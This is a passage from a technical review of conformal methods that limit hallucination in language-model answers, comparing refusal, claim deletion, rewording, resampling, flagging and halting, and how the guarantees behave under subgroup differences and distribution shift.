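Rewording individual claims could also break the links between them, as deletion does, but this rarely happened in the biographies. Among 619 claims from ten biographies, the researchers found 114 cases in which one claim could not be understood without another. Rewording or removing claims left only four of these unclear.

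The confidence threshold does not by itself guarantee any particular error rate. On ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the checker couldn't support 81% of the original claims. With a threshold of 80, the edited text kept 76% of the information, but 64% of its claims were still unsupported.

Rewording is also less useful when there is little to correct. In 100 blind comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the reworded answer more useful in 58 and the original in 21, and the rest were ties. But among the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, it chose the original in 12 and the reworded answer in three. In many of those 12, the two versions were about equally accurate and the original had more detail.

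### Guarantees for broader and hedged wording

To choose a threshold for a target error rate, Goren and colleagues pool the claims from all calibration answers. For each claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the system would select a true version. This value is 0 if the original claim is true, and 55 for the birthday above. They then set the system's threshold to a conformal quantile of these values. If claims are exchangeable, the error rate is within a margin ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

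The error rate is per original claim, and a claim the system removes entirely counts as correct. The biographies averaged about 50 claims, so a 10% target allows around five false claims in each.

Exchangeability is also a stronger assumption for claims than for answers. A model that has confused two people will get many claims in the same biography wrong, so those claims provide less evidence than the same number from separate answers. The experiments used 30% of the prompts for calibration, or about 55 biographies with 2,750 claims. For a 10% target at 90% confidence, ε would be about 0.9 percentage points if all the claims were independent, and six or seven points if errors clustered so strongly that each biography provided only as much evidence as a single claim. The actual value is probably in between. In 100 repetitions per model and dataset, the measured risk was close to the target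 on average but varied between calibration sets.

A developer could instead ask for a 90% probability that every statement in an answer is true. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof covers this case because it requires only that the output become vaguer as the threshold rises. For each calibration answer, the developer would record the lowest threshold above which every selected version is true.

Rewording can require a stricter threshold than deletion. Suppose the false claim that Curie's Chemistry prize came in 1921 has a score of 0.66, and the broader version "in the 1920s" has a score of 0.72. At a threshold just above 0.66, deletion removes the error, but rewording replaces one false statement with another. The developer records 0.66 for deletion and 0.72 for rewording. Rewording never allows a looser threshold than deletion, because both methods keep the same original claims at any given threshold.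 Rewording therefore keeps more information at the same target only if the broader claims add more than the stricter threshold removes. Goren and colleagues' results don't show whether they do, since their guarantee is per claim.

Both versions of the guarantee assume that each broader statement follows from the narrower one. If the model "broadens" 1867 to "the 1870s", a stricter threshold turns a true claim into a false one.

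Adding a hedge such as "probably" differs from making a claim broader, because an annotator can't label "Curie probably won the prize in 1921" true or false without a rule for what "probably" means. One possible rule is that the underlying claims should be right at least 70% of the time. A developer could check this by applying the confidence bounds used for selective risk to all the claims that the system marks as probable. The guarantee would cover the system's overall use of the word, and individual hedged claims could still be wrong.

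For selective abstraction, the guarantee covers the selected statements before the model combines them into prose. Goren and colleagues tested whether the statements survived that step in 500 answers, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. It rated 95.6% of the more than 24,000 statements as fully preserved, 2.1% as missing, and only 46 as changed in meaning. The judge looked for each selected statement in the final text, so this test wouldn't detect new claims that the model added while writing.

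### Drawing another answer instead of editing one

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* proposes drawing several complete answers and showing one that scores well enough, which avoids the errors that rewriting can introduce. In the terms used here, this is response-level intervention, although it aims to solve a problem caused by deleting sentences.

The system draws 20 answers to a question. A second model scores each claim, assuming the earlier claims in that answer are true, and the product of these scores is the answer's score. An answer with three claims at 0.9 scores 0.73, and one with ten such claims scores 0.35, so the threshold favours short answers as well as reliable ones. The system then picks at random from a set containing a refusal and every answer that reaches the threshold.

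Before filtering, the refusal has a fixed weight β, which was 0.1 in the experiments. The 20 answers share the remaining 0.9, or 0.045 each. If ten answers pass the filter, their combined weight is 0.45. Adding the refusal's 0.1 gives a total of 0.55, so the chance of a refusal is 0.1/0.55, or 18%. If two of those ten answers are wrong, the chance of showing a wrong answer is 0.09/0.55, or 16%. If only two answers pass, the chance of a refusal rises to 53%, and if none pass, the system always refuses.

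For each calibration question, the developer labels all 20 answers and computes the chance of showing a wrong one at each threshold. This chance is the loss, and it can rise as the threshold tightens, so the developer applies Angelopoulos and colleagues' correction for such losses before using conformal risk control.

The resulting guarantee covers the final text, because the user sees an answer exactly as the model wrote it. It limits joint risk, which counts an answer as wrong if any of its claims is false. It holds for a finite calibration set if the system draws a fixed number of answers and picks from them as described. Other samplers could search for high-scoring answers more efficiently. If they draw from all the model's possible answers above the threshold, the guarantee is known to hold only in the limit, as the number of answers per calibration question grows.

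The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, and compared the method with conformal factuality applied to whole sentences. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims and judged how useful the answers were. Both methods met their targets on the biographies.

On math problems, sentence deletion left very many solutions incomplete once the developer required at least 60% of outputs to be fully correct. The sampling method refused some problems, but the solutions it showed became more complete as the requirement became stricter. It mostly refuses hard problems, whereas deletion removes sentences from solutions to easy and hard problems alike.

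The results for biographies were mixed. At strict targets, the judge preferred the sampled answers to the edited ones when refusals were excluded. With refusals included, sentence deletion scored higher on average. When the system didn't refuse, the sampled biographies were also slightly more likely to contain an error. Sampling can only choose among answers the model can write. For an obscure person, all 20 may contain a mistake, but deletion can still keep a true sentence or two from one of them.

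## What the same error target promises at each level

Suppose one system refuses doubtful answers, another deletes doubtful claims, and both guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. Even if every assumption behind the guarantees holds, the two figures may not be comparable, because the 10% can be a share of all questions, of the answers shown, or of the claims in an average answer. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on language models that write database queries, lists three similar-sounding conformal guarantees that limit different errors: hallucinated answers, candidate sets with no acceptable answer, and filtered answers that still contain a false claim.

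### Ten percent of what

Imagine three models that each answer 100 questions, with ten claims per answer. No system has refused or edited anything yet.

| | Model A: one false claim in every answer | Model B: ten answers wholly false, 90 wholly true | Model C: one false claim in each of ten answers, 90 wholly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims out of 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Average false share per answer | 10% | 10% | 1% |
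| Answers with at least one false claim | 100% | 10% | 10% |

All three models meet a 10% target for the average share of false claims. If the 10% limit applies instead to the share of answers that contain an error, models B and C still meet it, but model A does not, because all of its answers contain one. Counting answers with errors also does not separate B from C, although B makes ten times as many false claims.

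Two of the guarantees are equivalent if a wrong answer is defined as one that contains any false claim. A joint-risk target and a conformal factuality target then both limit how often the user receives text with a false claim in it, and both count refusals and empty outputs as successes. A system that refuses whole answers under a 10% joint-risk target therefore gives the same guarantee as one that deletes individual claims under a 10% conformal factuality target.

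Whether the two guarantees match depends on how errors are labeled. Graders of question-answering systems often check only whether an answer agrees with a reference. If a user asks for the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize and the model replies "1911, when she was living in Warsaw", such a grader marks the answer correct because the year is correct. A claim-level annotator would mark the second part false, since Curie lived in Paris. With these labels, the refusing system gives a weaker guarantee than the deleting one at the same 10% error target.

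### Scattered and concentrated errors

How much each system must withhold depends on how errors are spread across answers. Suppose each of the ten claims in an answer has an independent 5% chance of being false. All ten are true in 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, of answers, so about 40% contain an error. To reach a selective risk of 10%, a system that refuses whole answers must refuse at least (0.401 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 33%, of them. Most of the withheld text would be true, because an answer with an error contains on average 1.25 false claims and 8.75 true ones. With a perfect claim score, a system that deletes single claims could remove every error by cutting 5% of claims.

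Now suppose that 5% of answers are wholly false and the rest wholly true. The share of false claims is still 5%, but the model already meets the 10% target without refusing anything. If the developer deletes every false claim anyway, the false answers end up empty, which amounts to refusing them.

The spread of errors matters even more if the refusing system has to limit the average false share. Kotte gives the minimum refusal rate as (μ − α)/(M − α), where α is the target, μ is the average loss before any refusals and M is the largest loss an answer can have. Suppose the target is 5% and the model gets 10% of its claims wrong. If every answer has one false claim in ten, μ and M are both 10%, and the system must refuse everything because no selection of these answers has a false share below 10%. If a tenth of the answers are wholly false instead, M is 100% and the minimum refusal rate is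 5/95, or 5.3%. In either case, a perfect claim filter could remove all the errors by deleting 10% of the claims.

Deletion never does worse than refusal when claim scores are perfect, but it can when they are imperfect. The next table gives the share of true claims that each method loses when at most 10% of questions may receive text with a false claim. All the methods use the same claim scores, with an AUROC of 0.8. The calculation assumes that the calibration set is large, that scores follow bell curves with the same spread for true and false claims, and that score errors are independent across claims.

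| Method | Scattered errors: each claim has a 5% chance of being false | Concentrated errors: 20% of answers are wholly false |
|---|---|---|
| Delete low-scoring claims | 35% | 62% |
| Refuse if the lowest claim score is too low | 64% | 4% |
| Refuse if the average claim score is too low | 65% | Under 0.1% |

With scattered errors, the deleting system has to catch 79% of false claims, and a threshold strict enough to do so also removes 35% of true ones. Refusal loses nearly twice as many true claims because rejecting an answer over one doubtful claim also discards the other nine. With concentrated errors, the deleting system has to delete every claim in half of the wholly false answers. To do that, it must catch 93% of false claims, which also removes 62% of true ones. The refusing system has an easier task because ten fairly low scores together are strong evidence that the whole answer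 is bad.

The last column overstates the advantage of refusal if scores within an answer are related. A model that has confused two people may be equally confident in all ten claims, so the ten scores provide little more evidence than one. If every claim in an answer has the same score, deletion and refusal are identical, and both lose 12% of true claims. With random scores and scattered errors, deletion loses 79% of true claims and refusal loses 75%, so claim-level filtering has no advantage unless the scores help distinguish true claims from false ones within an answer.

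### Empty answers

Suppose a filter processes 100 answers and leaves 60 of them empty. Of the other 40, 10 contain a false claim. Under conformal factuality, empty answers count as correct, so 90 of the 100 are correct and the filter meets a 10% error target. But a quarter of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. Joint and selective risk differ in the same way when a system refuses questions.

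If the guaranteed error rate is α and a share p of outputs are non-empty, the error rate among the non-empty outputs can be as high as α/p. When p is no larger than α, every non-empty output can be wrong without violating the guarantee. Chen and colleagues therefore also report non-vacuous empirical factuality, the share of fully correct outputs among those that keep at least one claim, which is 75% here.

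Rehman and Yeh's multi-hop experiments showed a wide gap of this kind, and it persists with a newer model. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applied claim filtering to GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B in systems that adapt their document searches to the question. On Natural Questions, 65.3% of GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered responses were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target left text in only 17.2% of responses, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. These figures imply that 1.9% of all responses contained an unsupported claim, well within the 5% allowance, but 10.9% of non-empty responses did.

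The results on TriviaQA were much better. With GPT-6 Luna, 51.2% of responses were non-empty at the same target, and 95.6% of those were fully supported. For Llama, the figures were 60.2% and 94.6%. So even with the same model and target, an overall guarantee can reflect what users read much better on one set of questions than on another.

A developer who needs to limit the error rate of non-empty outputs can treat empty ones as refusals and test the selective risk of the filtered answers. This takes more calibration data because the Hoeffding test, which needs at least 150 answered examples for a 10% target, now needs at least 150 non-empty ones. If only 17.2% of answers keep any text after filtering, the developer has to start with about 870 answers.

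### Refusing and flagging the same summaries

Few experiments intervene on both whole responses and single sentences using the same text and the same error target. Comparing a system that samples a complete new answer with one that deletes sentences does not isolate the effect of the level, because the sampling system can choose an answer that the deleting system never had. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, using medical summaries.

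Llama 3.3 70B summarised five kinds of source text. GPT-5 labelled each summary sentence as supported by the source or not. GPT-5 mini scored each sentence five times, and the systems used the average. The sentence-level system flagged low-scoring sentences for a human reviewer and left the draft intact. Two response-level systems withheld the whole summary if its lowest or average sentence score was too low.

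All three used conformal risk control with a 15% error target. For flagging, a summary counted as an error if it contained an unflagged, unsupported sentence. For refusal, a summary counted as an error if the system released it with any unsupported sentence. If the flagging system deleted sentences instead of marking them, it could use the same threshold to limit the same error, so it would delete the same share of sentences that it now flags.

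The table compares flagging with refusal based on the average score, across 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The rates among released summaries are approximations calculated from the published averages.

| Source text | Summaries refused | Released summaries with an unsupported sentence | Sentences flagged | Summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
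| Doctor–patient conversations | 59.3% | 39% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| Hospital stays | 56.8% | 35% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Radiology findings | 28.7% | 21% | 24.4% | 5.7% |
| Hospital discharge notes | 78.5% | 68% | 22.6% | 12.8% |
| Biomedical articles | 27.5% | 20% | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The lowest-score rule withheld 28.5% to 83.6% of summaries. It needlessly withheld 6% to 73% of the summaries that had no unsupported sentence, depending on the source text, and the average-score rule withheld 10% to 44% of them.

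The refusing systems met their target in the sense that conformal risk control guarantees. Joint risk under the average-score rule was between 14.6% and 15.9%, and Bedi and colleagues attribute the small excess over the target to random variation between splits. But about two thirds of the discharge summaries the rule released contained an unsupported sentence. Flagging releases every summary, so its error rate doesn't need to be adjusted for the share released.

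The two approaches had different error rates. Flagging's was below 15% everywhere, and 5.7% for radiology. One likely reason is that each sentence's score is an average of five three-level ratings, which can take only eleven values, so the threshold can't be tuned finely. Flagging would have needed fewer flags if it had used its full error allowance, so the table probably understates its advantage.

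For the discharge notes, even a perfect refusal rule would have had to withhold about three quarters of the summaries to meet a 15% joint target, so better scores would not have made refusal practical. The summaries averaged about 36 sentences, and 8.5% of the sentences were unsupported. The published refusal and error rates imply that roughly nine in ten summaries contained at least one unsupported sentence, close to the 96% expected if errors were independent. Refusal performs worst when errors are scattered across long documents, as they were here.

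Flagging needs a good scorer. When a small entailment model replaced GPT-5 mini, the system had to flag 40% to 74% of sentences. With Qwen3.5-4B as the scorer, it flagged every sentence on both datasets tested, which is no more selective than refusing every summary.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini summarised conversations and hospital stays, the system had to flag 37% to 62% of their sentences, compared with about 14% of Llama's. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that the scorer rates as only partly supported. The comparison with refusal covers only Llama's summaries, so the size of the gap for the other models is unknown. Deletion would also lose more than flagging in every case, since a reviewer can overrule a flag but can't see a deleted sentence.

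### Text shown and answers left untouched

Refusal methods are easier to compare because they can be matched on answer rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that error rates are comparable only at the same answer rate. A model trained to abstain has just one answer rate, but a threshold can be set to produce many, so the paper adjusts the threshold until the two rates match. At matched answer rates, the training method TruthRL had a lower average error rate than a threshold applied to the same starting model.

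An edited answer doesn't fit on this scale, because the system has neither refused the question nor shown the model's original answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that withholds an unsupported date but returns a supported location. We can't tell from the system's refusal rate whether the partial answer succeeded.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. Token coverage is the average share of each answer's text that the user sees. Coverage, as the paper defines it, is the share of answers that the user sees in full. A system that withholds a tenth of its answers and shows the rest in full scores 90% on both. A system that deletes one of ten equally long claims from every answer also has 90% token coverage, but its coverage is 0% because the user sees no answer in full.

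LEMON works differently from both. It is a small neural network that reads a language model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It estimates the risk of a false statement while the model is still writing. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops and the user keeps only the text up to that point.

In one test, Llama 2 13B answered search queries from supplied passages. At a token coverage of 90%, LEMON reduced the share of hallucinated text by more than 43% and left 73% of answers untouched. All of the missing text came from the other 27% of answers, which lost an average of 37% each. An operator who saw only the 90% figure might not realise that so many users received a truncated answer.

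Halting discards more true text than deletion but less than refusal. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and one is false, with every position equally likely. A perfect monitor that stops just before the error loses the true sentences after it, 4.5 on average. Perfect deletion loses none, and refusal loses all nine. But halting lets the system check the answer before it is complete and avoid generating the rest.

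LEMON had a better trade-off than token probability in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task. The area under the curve of hallucinated text against token coverage (lower is better) averaged 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probability. The models had 3 to 13 billion parameters and are now old.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried a range of thresholds but didn't calibrate any of them to a target, so these results carry no guarantee. A developer could add one with conformal risk control, using a loss of 1 if the visible text contains any false statement and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold can only stop an answer earlier, so this loss never rises as the threshold tightens, as the method requires. The share of the visible text that is false can still rise, as it can with claim deletion.

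### Costs and conditions for each intervention

Refusing systems and claim filters differ less in labelling work than in the number of labels they need. A refusing system needs one label per calibration answer and a claim filter needs up to one per claim, but to decide whether a long answer is entirely true, an annotator must check all its claims. For conformal factuality, the annotator can check claims in descending order of score and stop at the first false one, because the quantile depends only on that claim's score.

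The amount of computation depends mainly on the score. A system that refuses answers needs as much computation as one that flags sentences if it builds its answer score from sentence scores. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, using GPT-5 mini to score a summary's sentences for support cost between $0.001 and $0.066 per document. Claim-level systems usually need additional computation to split answers into claims and merge the claims back together.

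The table lists the main interventions. "Any false claim" includes every false claim the annotators would recognise. Each guarantee may hold on average or with a stated confidence, depending on how the developer calibrates it.

| Intervention | Unit | Event that the guarantee limits | What the user loses | Calibration labels | Extra computation | Favourable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
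| Refusal with a joint-risk target | Whole answer | A question receives a wrong answer | All true content in refused answers | Right or wrong for each answer | Almost none for token probabilities; ten or more samples for agreement | Short answers or concentrated errors; an operator who counts errors per question |
| Refusal with a selective-risk target | Whole answer | A shown answer is wrong | The same, usually with more refusals | The same, with enough answered examples | The same | Users who must rely on each answer they see |
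| Claim deletion | Claim | The remaining text contains any false claim | Low-scoring true claims, and sometimes context | True or false for claims, down to the highest-scoring false one | Splitting, scoring and merging | Long answers with scattered errors and claims that stand alone |
| Sentence deletion or flagging | Sentence | An unsupported sentence remains, or has no flag | Whole sentences if deleted; a reviewer's time if flagged | Supported or not for each sentence | Scoring each sentence | One point per sentence; a source to check against |
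| Deletion with a limit on the false share | Claim | The average share of false claims exceeds the target | Fewer true claims than under a strict no-error rule | True or false for every claim | The same as claim deletion | Readers who can tolerate an occasional error |
| Coherent filtering | Reasoning step | A remaining step is wrong or lacks its premises | Every step that rests on a deleted one | Labels for each filtered set of steps | Scoring, plus a graph of how steps depend on each other | Mathematics and other step-by-step reasoning |
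| Rewording | Claim | A selected statement is false, as a rate per original claim | Detail | True or false for each claim and its broader versions | Writing and scoring broader versions, then merging | Doubtful dates, places and numbers that have a true broader form |
| Halting during generation | Opening part of an answer | None in the LEMON experiments | Everything after the stopping point | None for calibration; labelled text to train the monitor | 6% to 8% more time per token for LEMON on Llama 2 13B | Live output, with errors that tend to come late |

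## When the guarantee stops holding

A conformal guarantee limits the average error rate over questions like those in the calibration set, with correctness defined by the calibration labels. It stops holding if the questions change, the labels are wrong, or the developer replaces part of the system. Even when it holds, one group of users can see far more errors than the target allows.

### Groups that do worse than the average

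A claim filter might handle 800 requests for biographies and 200 medical questions, and leave a false claim in 5% of the biographies and 30% of the medical answers. That is 40 + 60 = 100 faulty answers in 1,000, so the filter meets a 10% target overall, but the share of faulty medical answers is three times the target.

The simplest fix is to calibrate each topic separately. The medical threshold then becomes stricter, which removes more true claims from medical answers. The developer also needs enough labelled examples for every topic. Separate calibration doesn't work directly when groups overlap, because a medical question in Spanish, for example, belongs to two groups.

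Cherian, Gibbs and Candès handle overlapping groups by making the threshold a function of the prompt. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply the same underlying method to systems that return several answers, and set out the calculation. The developer describes each prompt by features, such as "medical: yes or no", and the threshold is a weighted sum of them. To choose the weights, the developer minimises a lopsided penalty. If u is a calibration example's recorded value minus its threshold, the penalty is

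(1 − α)u when u is positive, and α|u| when u is negative.

At a 10% target, a recorded value above the threshold counts as an error and is penalized nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it. With no features, the best threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the recorded values, as in the ordinary method. With one yes-or-no feature per topic, each topic's best threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of its own recorded values.

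The new prompt has no recorded value, so the method tries possible values. For each one, it refits the weights as if the new prompt were a calibration example with that value. It then uses the largest value that does not exceed its own fitted threshold. If the examples are exchangeable, the average error rate is at most α in every group that has a feature, even if the groups overlap, but the guarantee does not cover groups the developer didn't list. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, Ye and colleagues found that a single threshold exceeded the 10% target error rate on hard prompts and fell below it on easy ones, while the conditional thresholds stayed near the target at every level. They also note that no method can guarantee the target error rate for each individual prompt without further assumptions.

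A strict error target can leave little text in answers to a difficult group of prompts, so Cherian, Gibbs and Candès also let the target vary by prompt. The developer uses separate data to learn how loose the target must be for each kind of prompt to keep a useful share of the answer's claims. The system might then use a 5% target for a biography and a 25% target for an obscure medical question, and report the target with each answer. If half of the prompts get each target, the guarantee allows errors in up to 15% of outputs overall. Users see more text but have to notice that some answers have a much weaker guarantee.

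Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response*, argue that varying targets and simple linear models don't capture complicated groups. They calibrate within groups at the user's chosen target, and try to recover the lost text by combining several models to get better scores. Their filter treats the factuality of a text as the product of its claims' scores. In a simple version with claims scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the product is 0.855 for the first two and 0.684 for all three, so a cut-off of 0.8 keeps the first two. Noh and colleagues report that the method met its targets, kept substantially more claims than earlier methods and took less time. It needs access to several models, and groups that are large enough to calibrate.

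Answers of different lengths also form groups with different error rates, especially with claim filters. If each false claim has an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold, a false claim will remain in 5% of answers that started with one and 26% of answers that started with six. Systems that withhold whole answers also make more mistakes on long ones, but the score can fall as false claims accumulate, which makes the system more likely to withhold the answer.

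### Groups inside groups

Salem and colleagues use separate thresholds for nested groups of questions in systems that show or withhold whole answers. A question might belong to "hard medical questions", "medicine" and "all questions". The system tries the narrowest group's threshold first. If the question fails it, or the group has too few examples to set one, the system tries the next larger group.

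The developer sets each threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of groups, so that all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence. With five groups, the permitted chance of failure is 1% for each, and a group needs at least 44 answered calibration examples without an error to support a 10% target, compared with 29 if there were only one group.

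The main test used 1,172 multiple-choice school science questions, grouped by difficulty, with a 10% target for selective risk. The table gives averages over 500 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves.

| Model | Answer rate, one threshold | Answer rate, nested groups | Splits above target, one threshold | Splits above target, nested groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
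| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

With the single threshold, the risk exceeded its target more often than the permitted 5% of the time. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. But their rule, like COIN's, picks the most lenient threshold that passes, and that alone can invalidate the stated confidence level.

Most of the benefit of nested groups came from answering fewer questions. With a single threshold at its usual answer rate, error in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of splits. When Salem and colleagues tightened the threshold to match the nested method's answer rate, this happened in 1.0% of splits for Qwen and 2.0% for Llama, compared with 1.0% and 2.2% for nested groups. The nested method still has an advantage because it finds a safe answer rate automatically, while the matched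 threshold could be set only once that rate was known.

Its guarantee also allows the total error rate for hard questions to exceed 10%, even when every bound holds. A hard question that fails the threshold for hard questions can still pass the general one, and the bound on the general threshold averages errors over questions of every difficulty.

### New questions and new kinds of error

When an average hides a subgroup's high error rate, the overall rate rises if that subgroup makes up more of the questions. If half of the questions in the opening example were medical, instead of a fifth, the share of faulty answers would rise from 10% to 17.5%, even with the same model and filter.

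Salem and colleagues simulated a shift in question difficulty by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing on a mixture in which half were hard. With a single threshold, risk exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced these rates to 0%, 0% and 11%. "Hard" meant that the model itself had low confidence, so the shift directly targeted the score. Results were similar when difficulty was defined by a different model's confidence, with a single threshold failing in 31% to 39% of trials and separate thresholds in 2% to 7%.

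Separate thresholds help only if the calibration set contains the kind of question that later becomes common. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen on easy questions alone and tested it on hard ones, 23.3% of the answers shown were wrong.

Claim filters are vulnerable in the same way. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on 50 labelled examples of GPT-4's output from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment, then applied it to answers from small open models. The share of fully correct outputs fell below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest on mathematics problems. The filter did better when calibrated on 50 examples from the open model itself. When Qwen3 4B wrote the answers, some entailment scores met the target even with the GPT-4 examples, but they kept few true claims and were less dependable with other models. Part of the drop may come from differences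 in labelling, because people labelled the GPT-4 examples and GPT-5 nano labelled the test claims.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues kept the same questions but changed the errors in the answers. They had GPT-5 nano rewrite 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer as plausible false ones. The model kept a false claim only if it rated the claim as one it might have generated itself, and otherwise tried again. The share of fully correct outputs fell sharply as the proportion of false claims rose. Very strict targets recovered some of the loss, but only by removing many more true claims.

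This is a severe test because it selects convincing errors. As with long answers, a system that withholds whole answers may perform better if its score reflects all the claims in an answer.

Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration answers as well. When 25% of the claims in the test answers were false, calibrating with 10% false claims left the share of correct outputs below the target, but calibrating with 25% or 50% raised it to about the target or higher. The share of outputs with any claims left fell substantially. The developer also has to guess how common the new errors will be, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low.

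### Moving a threshold to another dataset

Kotte tested thresholds for whole answers on 16 transfers between datasets. In each case, the model's error rate on the new data was above the target before any refusals. A fixed threshold missed the target on 14 of the 16.

Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each graded answer. It missed the target in 14 of 16 cases with all seven step sizes tested. The printed formula may be part of the reason, because it lowers the threshold after too many errors, which causes more answers to be shown. But in a test of gradual change over time, the method cut the violation rate from 60% to 4%, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

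Reversing the sign would not be enough to control selective risk, because the formula counts a refusal as zero error and so steers joint risk towards the target instead.

A more cautious repair is to monitor the system and approve a threshold only when the new data support it. Kotte's monitor receives the correct answer to every question, including refused ones, and its stated error probability stays valid no matter how often the developer checks the results. It approved none of the 16 transfers. On data where the target was achievable, it showed between 65% and 97% of answers. The drawback is that someone has to grade every question.

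### Reweighting the calibration set

A developer may be able to adapt to new questions without labelling any of them. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for claim filters by weighting each calibration example by how common it is now divided by how common it was during calibration.

If the share of medical questions rises from one-fifth to half, each medical example gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each biography gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The threshold is the value at which the cumulative weight of the sorted examples, as a fraction of the total weight, reaches 1 − α. The total includes the weight of the new question, which the method places at the strictest end of the list because its recorded value is unknown.

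If the weights are exactly right, the filter again meets its target on average, but uneven weights make the threshold noisier. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 examples here provide about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. The filter can also become too strict on topics that were rare during calibration. Suppose one kind of question is now 100 times as common as before, and the calibration examples have a total weight of 500. A new question of that kind has a weight of 100, which is 100/600, or 17%, of the total. Because that exceeds a 10% target, the filter has to delete every claim in the answer.

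In practice, the developer doesn't know the weights. CoFact estimates them by learning to tell old questions and answers from new ones, which requires text but no labels. It runs several estimators at once, each covering a different period, and gives more influence to those that have recently performed well. This lets it respond to both sudden and gradual changes.

Hu and colleagues make two main assumptions about the change. First, the probability that a claim is true depends only on the prompt, the answer and its claims, and this relation stays fixed. A statement naming a country's current president can break this assumption, because the same text can become false after an election. Second, the new data contain nothing absent from the calibration data. This assumption is needed because no weight can make up for missing examples. The estimator must also be flexible enough to represent the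 true weights.

Under these and some technical assumptions, the average error rate over T questions differs from the target by an amount on the order of

max{(V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of calibration examples and V is the total amount of change in the question distribution. The gap shrinks to zero only if V grows more slowly than T. If the questions keep changing at a constant rate, the bound doesn't shrink to zero, however long the system runs. It also covers the average over the whole period, so a bad week can hide behind several good ones.

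The main tests simulated four kinds of change over 2,000 questions. The target was for 90% of outputs to contain no false claims. The ranges in the table cover all four kinds.

| Data | Method | Outputs with no false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Ordinary claim filter | 81–83% | 91% |
| Medical answers | Conditional method | 94–95% | 36–40% |
| Medical answers | CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% |
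| Biographies | Ordinary claim filter | 88% | 78% |
| Biographies | Conditional method | 72–73% | 91% |
| Biographies | CoFact | 90% | 75% |

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès developed the conditional method. Its poor result on the biographies is surprising, since the ordinary filter missed the target by only about two percentage points. The simulated change was therefore mild and probably doesn't explain the whole failure. The choice of features may also have contributed.

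Hu and colleagues also tested the methods on real chatbot prompts in the order people sent them, using the first half for calibration. Both older methods were below the target most of the time. CoFact also fell short for the first 50 questions, but got close to the target after about 150. Developers who use it can expect more errors just after a change, before the estimator has seen enough new questions.

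### When refused answers are never graded

Some developers can collect feedback from users as the system runs, for instance through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But users can't grade an answer that the system withheld. If the threshold is too strict, the developers may never find out that the withheld answers were right.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) addresses this with a method called ExAUL, which gives each possible threshold (1,000 in the experiments) a probability of being used. For every question, it draws a threshold at random using these probabilities, shows or withholds the answer, and then raises the probability of thresholds that would have done well. Because the draws are random, it still occasionally uses lenient thresholds, which produce new grades.

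ExAUL learns about many thresholds from each question. If an answer scores 0.7 and the system draws a threshold of 0.5, the user sees the answer and grades it. That grade applies to every threshold up to 0.7, because the system would have shown the same answer at any of them. If the system draws 0.9 instead, it refuses, and learns only that it would have refused at every threshold above 0.7. ExAUL adjusts for how likely it was to get each piece of information, so that it doesn't undercount outcomes it rarely observes.

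Over a long run, the method assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, about 1 to a wrong one and about α to a refusal. As in Chow's rule, showing an answer is better than refusing only if its chance of being wrong is below about α. This is stricter than necessary for controlling selective risk, which allows some riskier answers as long as the average risk among shown answers stays below α.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions, so it doesn't require exchangeable data. The excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. If the system didn't share grades across 1,000 thresholds, the comparable bound would be about 32 times as large, so it would take about 1,000 times as many questions to get the same bound as with sharing.

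Even with sharing, the guarantee is loose. With 30,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds and 90% confidence, the published bound allows selective risk to exceed the target by about 7 percentage points if the system answers every question and 14 if it answers half. The excess was smaller in a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% target, where the error rate among the GPT-5.4 answers shown fell to about 11%, compared with 19% without refusals.

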